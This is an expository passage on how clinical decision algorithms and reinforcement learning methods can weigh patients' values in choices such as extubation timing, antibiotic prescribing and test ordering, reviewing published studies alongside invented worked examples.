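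Doctors may also decline to provide treatment they judge futile, which can mean two things. They may predict that the treatment can't achieve its physical aim, a forecast they are best placed to make. Or they may think it might work but that the chance seems too small or the result too poor, which is a judgement about values. The firefighter who had survived intensive care would have gone through it all again for a one-in-a-hundred chance of seeing his sons. A doctor who called that chance futile could agree with him about the odds and still be overriding how he weighed the outcomes. The doctor may have good reasons, such as the suffering that treatment would cause a patient who can no longer agree to it, but should state them so that a second doctor, an ethics committee or a court can review them.

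A program should therefore treat these people's contributions differently. A refusal should remove an option, not just add a penalty. The patient's values should set the weights. Medical expertise should inform the forecasts and the list of workable treatments. A developer who averages survey answers from doctors, patients and relatives loses these distinctions.

### The daughter's burden and the next patient's bed

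The daughter may lose sleep and income while her father is in intensive care, and may have to care for him afterwards. On the standard view, her burden counts only as far as it matters to him. It often will matter, since most of the frail older people in the study of care preferences after an illness said that supporting those close to them was important. But if his weights already include her burden, a reward that adds it separately counts it twice.

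The daughter's life matters as much as her father's, so the standard view can seem harsh. But her burden is usually a better argument for paid leave or help at home than for extubating him on a different day. Letting it influence his treatment is also risky, because when he can't speak, the person reporting his wishes would stand to gain.

A patient waiting for a bed has a different kind of claim. Per 100 patients, extubating today saves 164 ventilated days among survivors and leads to one more death. Suppose that each of those days frees a bed for someone who needs it, and that each day without a bed raises that person's risk of death by one percentage point. The freed beds would then prevent about 1.6 deaths, more than the one that early extubation adds. Deaths prevented and deaths added would be equal if the risk rose by about 0.6 percentage points per day. This argument doesn't apply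 if the unit has empty beds.

A penalty on ventilated days can represent the patient's discomfort or other people's need for the bed. A patient can waive the penalty for his own discomfort by saying he would accept a long time on the machine, but he can't waive the one for other people's need. When a reward penalises ventilator time or length of stay with a single number, it is unclear which of the two the number represents. A hospital that wants to count both should give them separate terms.

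The second term raises a question of fairness between patients. Harsanyi suggested judging such questions as if you had an equal chance of being each person affected, in this case the patient in the bed or the one waiting for it. He argued that someone in that position would choose the option with the highest average utility. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but concluded that the person would protect whoever was worst off. Under either view, the hospital needs a rule for everyone, and a doctor shouldn't quietly apply one to a single patient.

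### Should a system rank treatments at all?

A system that ranks treatments can displace the patient's values even if a doctor makes the final decision. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued this about IBM's Watson for Oncology, which labelled cancer treatments as recommended, worth considering or not recommended. It ranked them by how long patients survived without the disease, although some patients care more about comfort than living longer.

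McDougall objected that the values behind the ranking were not the patient's own, and that the system did not show doctors and patients that the ranking depended on values at all. Discussing the patient's wishes afterwards would not be enough, because the patient would be reacting to a list already ordered by someone else's priorities. McDougall proposed "value-flexible" systems, in which each patient's values determine the ranking.

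In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci argues that McDougall confuses AI with machine learning and underestimates machine learning, which could take a patient's values into account better than an overworked oncologist. Di Nucci also argues that McDougall confuses giving advice with making a decision. On Di Nucci's view, respect for autonomy requires involving patients in the decision, but not in producing the evidence-based advice that comes before it.

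The criticism about terminology doesn't affect McDougall's argument, because ranking by survival raises the same problem whatever the software is called. The point about personalised medicine largely supports McDougall, who wanted systems to personalise treatment. It is also hard to reconcile with Di Nucci's own conclusion that including the patient's point of view might make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical.

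The distinction between advice and decisions is more important, but a ranking combines evidence with value judgments. The deaths in the invented choice are forecasts, but ranking waiting first also requires a view about how many days on a ventilator are as bad as one death. A system could address Di Nucci's worry about opacity by showing the forecasts first, then how the patient's weights turn them into a ranking. Survival-based rankings aren't purely medical either, since they assume that survival matters most.

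In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) rejected Di Nucci's suggestion that the original argument was apocalyptic, and replied that medical AI creates both risks and opportunities for shared decisions.

Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, try to make the dispute easier to test. They separate decisional autonomy, which is roughly the ability to make a choice that fits one's values and a sound understanding of the facts, from practical autonomy, the ability to act on that choice. How Watson presented its results might affect decisional autonomy, and how it produced its knowledge might affect practical autonomy. They also suggest measuring value-congruence, which is how closely patients' choices match the values they express. This measure comes from research on patient decision aids.

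For the invented choice, researchers could ask patients how they weigh survival, reintubation and speech, then show some of them a ranked list and others only the forecasts, and compare how often the choices in each group fit the patients' answers. They would need to ask about values before showing anyone the list, because a patient who sees "wait" at the top might afterwards say that survival had always mattered most. The choice would then look congruent because the list had changed the patient's values.

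Evidence on AI in shared decision making is limited so far. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes a systematic review of 39 publications on using AI to plan care together with patients. The publications ranged from trials to conceptual papers, so the reviewers couldn't calculate an overall effect. In a second review, of 26 studies, patients often found AI decision aids understandable and useful, while clinicians worried about outdated information, missing risk factors and bias.

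## How can an algorithm advise without one fixed reward?

A system that ranks treatments by each patient's values, as McDougall proposed, can't have one set of values built in during training. Some algorithms instead remove clearly worse treatments and leave the rest of the choice to people. Others show how the best treatment changes with the weights placed on different outcomes, estimate an individual patient's weights, or learn which outcomes take priority.

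### Returning every treatment that isn't clearly worse

Set-valued rules leave the most choice to people. *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson, 2018) describes one that doesn't require anyone to decide how much of one outcome is worth giving up for another. Clinicians supply only a threshold for each outcome, which is the smallest difference that would lead them to change a patient's treatment if everything else stayed the same. With two treatments and two outcomes, the rule returns one treatment alone if it is better by at least the threshold on one outcome and isn't worse by the threshold or more on the other. Otherwise it returns both.

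In the invented example, if patients are extubated today, survivors spend about two fewer days on a ventilator, but one more patient in every 100 dies. If the rule considers only those two outcomes, its thresholds determine what it returns.

| Smallest difference in deaths that matters, per 100 | Smallest difference in ventilated days that matters | The rule returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Extubate today |
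| 0.5 | 1 | Both |
| 0.5 | 3 | Wait |
| 2 | 3 | Both |

So thresholds can settle the choice just as weights do. In the first row, the rule ignores the extra death because it falls below the threshold. That is hard to reconcile with the definition, since most clinicians would change treatment to prevent one death in 1,000 if all else were equal. With a threshold that low, the rule could never return extubation today as the only option.

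The rule also ignores how far a difference exceeds its threshold. In the second row, it would still return both options if waiting prevented ten deaths per 100 instead of one.

Laber and colleagues applied the method to CATIE, an 18-month schizophrenia trial that randomised patients to a new drug if they stopped their first one. Their outcomes were symptoms and body mass index, which they included because several of the drugs cause weight gain. They put both outcomes on a percentile scale and treated a difference of five points as large enough to matter.

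For 295 patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects, the rule compared olanzapine with three alternatives. For a patient in the middle of both scales, the fitted models estimated that olanzapine would score about 6.5 points better on symptoms and 8 points worse on weight. The rule returned both options for every patient, so it identified the conflict between symptoms and weight but didn't narrow the choice.

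For 56 patients whose first drug hadn't worked, the rule compared clozapine with the other drugs. Clozapine was about 19 points better on symptoms and only 2 points worse on weight, so the rule returned clozapine alone for most patients. For roughly the leanest quarter, the predicted difference in weight exceeded five points, so the rule returned both options. But chance could easily explain the trend behind this distinction (p = 0.27), and the rule ignores the uncertainty in such estimates.

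Clozapine also has other significant side effects and requires close monitoring. The two outcomes included neither, so the rule could drop the alternatives without accounting for the main reasons a patient might prefer them.

Choosing the first drug was harder because its results depend on later treatment, which the second-stage rule often leaves to the clinician. The algorithm considers each later rule a clinician might follow and returns every first treatment recommended under at least one of them. In CATIE it found 61,659 possible later rules. For one example patient, the recommendation was the newer drugs under some rules and either the newer drugs or an older one, perphenazine, under others, so the algorithm returned both. Leaving more choices open for later means the algorithm can rule out fewer treatments now, which would be a serious problem over the hundreds of decisions in a ventilated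 patient's stay.

Laber and colleagues also ran simulations in which patients weighed two outcomes differently. They compared two fixed-weight composite scores with a set-valued rule, assuming a clinician picked the better treatment from the set 75% of the time. When only 10% of patients faced a serious conflict between the outcomes, the composites did well unless their weights were badly wrong. When 45% or 80% faced one, a composite with slightly wrong weights could do almost as badly as always picking the worse treatment from the set.

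The set-valued rule did about equally well whatever the patients wanted, but much of its success came from the imagined clinician. When conflicts were common, the rule removed few treatments, and its results approached those of a clinician working without an algorithm who was right 75% of the time.

### Keeping the outcomes apart

A program can also learn a separate return for each outcome and discard an action only if another does better on all of them. Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt (2018), in *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units*, used this approach to decide when to order four blood tests. These tests guide treatment, but they cost money, cause discomfort and take blood from patients who are often anaemic already. The program kept four scores for each test:

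- whether the patient's organ failure score had just risen sharply;
- whether a treatment such as dialysis or antibiotics started in the next hour;
- how far the result was likely to differ from the last one;
- the cost, which counted for less as time passed since the last test.

Discarding dominated actions rules out few options here. Ordering a test usually costs more than not ordering it but provides more information, so neither action is better in every respect. As the number of outcomes grows, fewer actions can be discarded. If outcomes were unrelated, one of two treatments would be better on every outcome half the time with two outcomes, one time in eight with four, and less than 1% of the time with eight.

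Cheng and colleagues therefore added a second step to get a single recommendation. The program orders a test only if ordering scores higher than not ordering on all four measures, after adding some slack to the cost score. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* explains that the amount of slack expresses how much priority each measure has. Cheng and colleagues set the slack to make the program order about as many tests as doctors had, so the trade-off came from the same ordering habits the researchers wanted to improve.

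In records from 2,424 admissions, the program recommended 44% fewer white blood cell counts and 27% fewer lactate tests than doctors had ordered. But when it recommended a test several hours in a row and the doctors ordered none in between, the study counted only the first recommendation. That may explain much of the reduction, since the slack was meant to make the program's total match the doctors'.

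The off-policy evaluation is also doubtful. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* notes that it estimated a higher information gain for a policy ordering tests at random 1% of the time than for the doctors, who ordered far more tests. The likely cause is a poor model of how often doctors order tests. The review also criticizes the organ failure score, because doctors test the sickest patients most often and those patients tend to stay sick, whatever the tests show.

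### Showing the whole trade-off

Researchers can train a policy for each of many weights, instead of choosing one weight, and show what each policy would achieve. Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020) did this for antibiotics in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, using 15,806 urine samples from women with urinary tract infections at two Boston hospitals. Doctors have to prescribe days before laboratory results arrive. Broad-spectrum drugs are more likely to work, but heavy use of them breeds resistant bacteria.

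The reward gave ω points if the drug would work and 1 − ω points if it was a first-line drug (not broad-spectrum). A policy that maximises this reward chooses a broad-spectrum drug only if that raises the chance of success by more than (1 − ω)/ω. This threshold is about 14 percentage points when ω = 0.88 and about 9 when ω = 0.92.

This study avoided the main difficulty of off-policy evaluation. The laboratory had tested each sample against all four drugs, so the researchers knew which drugs would have worked, even if the patient never took them. The table compares the doctors with two of the learned policies on 3,941 later samples.

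| | Ineffective prescriptions | Broad-spectrum prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| Policy using many broad-spectrum drugs | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| Policy using almost none | 10.7% | 0.9% |

Both policies beat the doctors on both measures, so we can prefer them to the doctors' choices without setting an exchange rate between the two. But the table covers only two outcomes, and doctors may have avoided some drugs because of allergies or side effects. Choosing between the policies does require an exchange rate, because the first prevents 1.8 more ineffective prescriptions per 100 patients but uses 29.5 more broad-spectrum drugs, or about 16 for each additional ineffective prescription it prevents.

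A patient's own weights can't settle that choice, because the patient benefits from a drug that is more likely to work, while much of the harm from resistance falls on people who will be ill later. A hospital or health authority could choose a point on the curve, but it would also need to know how much resistance 16 prescriptions cause. The study didn't measure this, since it counted prescriptions rather than resistant infections.

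Boominathan and colleagues also let the program leave cases to the doctor, with a small bonus for doing so. When it left 45% of cases, it cut ineffective prescriptions by 2.0 percentage points among the rest. When it left 85%, it cut them by 3.1 points. Across all patients, the reductions were about 1.1 and 0.5 points, so interrupting doctors less often prevented fewer ineffective prescriptions. The size of the bonus sets how many ineffective prescriptions count as much as one interruption.

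### Estimating one patient's weights

The next group of methods estimates what each patient wants and then recommends a treatment. Luckett and colleagues tried to infer patients' weights from what clinicians did. *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for chronic conditions that instead uses patients' answers to a questionnaire they complete before each decision. The questionnaire might include choices between outcomes, satisfaction ratings or questions about quality of life.

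The method assumes that each patient has a fixed set of weights that add up to 1, and that these weights influence the patient's answers. It estimates how likely each possible set of weights is, given the answers so far, and separately predicts the outcomes of each treatment. Multiplying the average estimated weights by the predicted outcomes gives each treatment's score. Like set-valued rules, the algorithm works backwards from the last decision.

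Because only the average weights enter the score, a vague answer can lead to the same advice as a clear one. Suppose treatment A scores 0.8 for pain relief and 0.4 for physical function, and treatment B scores 0.5 and 0.6. A is better if pain relief has a weight above 0.4. A patient who clearly gives it 0.5 gets A. So does a patient whose answers fit 0.2 and 0.8 equally well, because the average is also 0.5, although B would be better if the true weight were 0.2. Zitovsky and colleagues propose variants that account for this uncertainty and limit how much a patient can lose from it, though asking another question might be better still.

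The method also assumes that the records and answers capture every way preferences affect a patient's treatment and recovery. The assumption fails, for example, if a daughter tells the doctor privately that her father dreads surgery and the doctor acts on it.

Preferences may also change during treatment. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, give the example of a student with epilepsy. While living in a city, he may accept more seizures and give up driving in return for a clearer head, then reverse that decision after moving to the suburbs. At each stage, their method uses a new questionnaire to estimate how the patient weighs effectiveness against side effects, and applies that weight to the stage's outcomes. It then builds a decision tree that a doctor can read. If the treatment changes what the patient wants, it is unclear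 whether today's choice should serve the patient's current preferences or the later ones.

*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, October 2026) addresses the effort of asking questions. Clinicians see two sets of outcomes for a patient of a given age and sex and say which is better. The method picks the next question by how much the answer is likely to reveal about which treatment is better. In the invented choice, if a reintubation counts as 5 ventilated days, the advice changes when a death counts as 124 ventilated days. Learning whether a clinician would say 30 or 40 wouldn't change the advice, so the method would ask about values nearer 124.

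Giordani and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 partly simulated Parkinson's patients with 13 outcomes. When the treatments differed moderately, the method's error in estimating the treatment effect after 80 questions was less than half that of the next best method. Two other methods did equally well when the treatments hardly differed.

The method measures a treatment's effect as the probability that clinicians would prefer a treated patient's outcome to a similar untreated patient's. This measure has the same problem as the win ratio. Most pairs of patients include no death, so the method could favour extubating today no matter how much worse clinicians consider a death than a day on a ventilator.

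It also models a single average clinician, although Thoral and colleagues found that doctors given the same facts often disagree. Giordani and colleagues say that clinical use would require answers from real clinicians and ideally from patients.

A deeply sedated patient couldn't answer these questions, and many patients are still sedated when they become ready for weaning. People having planned surgery could complete a questionnaire beforehand, and an awake patient with a breathing tube could answer a few questions by nodding, but not 80. Latent Utility Q-Learning accepts many kinds of preference data, so it could use a relative's answers. Researchers would have to learn how relatives' answers relate to patients' own, and since surrogates often mispredict even yes-or-no choices, the estimated weights would probably be imprecise.

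### Learning an order of priority

Some people may not trade outcomes at a steady rate. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, assume that decision-makers have several rewards in order of priority, and consider the second only when two options are close enough on the first. Their method, LORI, uses a record of choices between pairs of options to estimate the rewards, their order and how large a difference must be to matter. Under a strict priority, a one-in-a-billion difference in the risk of death could decide the choice, but LORI's threshold allows such a small difference to be ignored.

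The first test of LORI used simulated cancer patients. The simulated experts' first priority was to keep the average white blood cell count above a safe level, and their second was to shrink the tumour. LORI predicted 92.4% of new choices correctly, compared with 89.1% for a method that learned a single reward. But the test favoured LORI because the experts did follow an order of priority.

The second test used about 2.5 million comparisons from liver allocation in the United States. Hüyük and colleagues described each match by the patient's need, based on how long they would survive without a transplant, and by the benefit, the number of extra days a transplant would give them. Under the single reward, one day's difference in need counted as much as about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference in need was. LORI put need first, so once two patients differed by more than about 65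 days in need, no difference in benefit could change the result.

This fits the American system, which offers livers by urgency and lets doctors decline an offer that suits their patient poorly. But matching how the system works doesn't show that 65 days is the right threshold.

Ignoring small differences on the first priority can also make a single person's preferences circular. Suppose fewer deaths is the first priority and fewer ventilated days is the second, but differences below 1.5 deaths per 100 are ignored. Extubating today then beats waiting, because it saves two ventilated days and adds only one death per 100. A riskier plan with 22 deaths per 100 and two ventilated days beats extubating today for the same reason. But waiting beats the riskier plan, because it has two fewer deaths per 100. A program using this rule could accept one extra death per 100 at each step and end up with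 a plan that the rule ranks below the one it started with.

### Limits that no gain can buy off

Removing a dangerous dose from the list of options rules it out completely, whereas a large enough expected gain could outweigh a penalty. Bad outcomes can't be removed in the same way, because treatment changes only how likely they are. A common solution is a constrained decision problem, in which the program maximises the expected reward while keeping the expected total of a separate measure of harm at or below a limit. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) applies this approach to sepsis and notes that conventional studies put no such limits on treatment or on the patient's condition.

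A system can use both penalties and limits. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) penalises vasopressors in its reward for sepsis treatment, but they are still worth using if they help enough. It separately sets a limit of 8.5 mmol/L on blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. Similarly, *VentAgent* (2026) restricts six ventilator settings to safe ranges and keeps separate scores for oxygen, acid balance and strain on the lungs. The lung strain score includes a penalty for high lung pressures.

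Setting limits also involves value judgements. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a safety cost to catch hazards that the reward may not penalise enough. It counts how many of three clinical criteria a patient violates, weighting them equally by default. Three slight violations therefore count three times as much as one extreme violation.

A limit on an expected total also limits only the average, so a high risk for one patient can be balanced by a low risk for another. A limit on each patient's risk avoids this. But if that limit were 15% for reintubation, the unit could not extubate anyone in the invented choice today, even a patient who understood the 18% risk and accepted it. A patient who arrives with a lactate of 10 is already above a limit of 8.5, so the program also needs a rule for when no treatment can meet the limit.

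### The procedures a tool would join

In shared decision-making, clinicians explain the options and likely results, the patient or surrogate explains what matters, and they decide together. *Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults* combines trials of ways to support surrogates. Across ten randomised trials, the support made no clear difference to mortality (relative risk 1.03, range 0.98 to 1.08). Among all patients, time in intensive care was 0.8 days shorter with support, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In nine of the trials, patients who died spent about two fewer days in intensive care with support, possibly because families and doctors recognised sooner when treatment was no longer helping.

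The effects on families vary. According to *Recovery after critical illness*, one trial of planned end-of-life meetings and a bereavement leaflet reduced relatives' anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress three months after the death, but a large end-of-life care programme for nurses had no effect. *A multicomponent family support intervention in intensive care units* describes the evidence for structured family support as modest.

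A time-limited trial is an agreement to use a treatment for a set period and then review it. Treatment continues if the patient has improved; otherwise the team withdraws it and concentrates on comfort. *Admission to intensive care* explains that forecasts become more stable once doctors have seen how a patient responds, and that families get time to understand the situation and say what the patient would want. Those involved must agree on what counts as improvement, but they don't have to settle in advance how small a chance of recovery is worth pursuing.

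Hospitals already use time-limited trials. *Characterizing the Use of Time-Limited Trials in Patients With Acute Respiratory Failure* (Moy, Law and colleagues, 2024) covers patients ventilated for at least two days at one American centre. A summary by the scientific publisher JoVE reports that 36 of the 176 patients had a time-limited trial.

There is less evidence that time-limited trials help. EE+ POEM Archive's *Patient-centered time-limited trials of therapies may reduce nonbeneficial care* (2026) claims only a possible benefit. The University of Pennsylvania's PAIR Center is studying the trials in five hospitals and hypothesizes that they will shorten stays and improve families' experiences. *Harming patients by provision of intensive care treatment* asks whether it is right to offer them to people who are unlikely to survive. If one patient in 20 recovers, the other 19 go through intensive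 care and die anyway. Some of the survivors that Donaldson and colleagues interviewed would accept those odds, but the typical survivor wanted much better odds.

A forecasting program could help both sides set the review date and decide what improvement to look for. In the invented example, the family and team could also agree before extubation whether to put the tube back if breathing fails and, if so, how many days to keep it in before reviewing the decision.

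### Both options on one page

A tool for the invented choice could give no recommendation and show this instead:

| Of 100 patients like this one (invented figures) | Extubate today | Wait two days |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after 28 days | 79 | 80 |
| Don't need the tube put back | 82 | 90 |
| Don't get pneumonia | 94 | 91 |
| Average days on the ventilator, survivors | 4 | 6 |
| Days able to speak, of the first 10, survivors | 6 | 4 |
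| Living independently after six months | Not known | Not known |
| May suit someone who | wants the tube out and wants to talk, and accepts a slightly higher risk of dying | most wants to avoid dying or having the tube put back |

The patient, or a daughter speaking for him, can choose from this table without assigning a numerical weight to death. With only two options, asking for the choice is more direct than inferring it from a questionnaire about weights.

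The display can still influence the answer. "79 or 80 survive" and "5% more deaths" describe the same forecasts, but the second sounds more alarming. Real forecasts would also need margins of error.

The forecasts depend on what else the patient would accept. Suppose he refuses to have the tube put back, a third of reintubated patients would have died anyway, and everyone who needs the tube dies without it. Deaths would then rise to 33 with extubation today and about 27 with waiting, and the gap would grow from one death to about six. A tool that recorded his refusal but kept the old forecasts would seriously mislead him.

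This approach suits decisions that are few and large. The weaning system that Prasad and colleagues built makes 144 decisions a day, too many for a family to discuss. Small decisions like these still need a reward, but the patient's choice in a large decision can help set it. If he chooses extubation today after considering only deaths, reintubations and ventilated days, his penalties satisfy L + 8R < 164, and the program can use weights that satisfy this inequality for his sedation and ventilator settings.

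### What has been tried on patients

None of the studies of these algorithms used them to guide patients' care. Laber and colleagues used data from randomised trials, so confounding doesn't distort the drug comparisons, but they derived their rules after the trials had ended. The laboratory-test, antibiotic and liver studies used old records. Latent Utility Q-Learning, APP-RL and targeted active learning have been tested only in simulations. Among the approaches in this section, only the human procedures have prospective evidence from patients.

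A conventional trial might also miss the benefit of such a tool. Suppose half of patients prefer extubation today and half prefer to wait. In one group of hospitals, doctors choose at random, and in the other, every patient gets the option they prefer. If preferences are unrelated to prognosis, both groups will average 20.5 deaths per 100 patients and the same number of ventilator-free days. A trial with deaths or ventilator-free days as its main outcome would find no effect, although half the patients in the first group got the option they didn't want.
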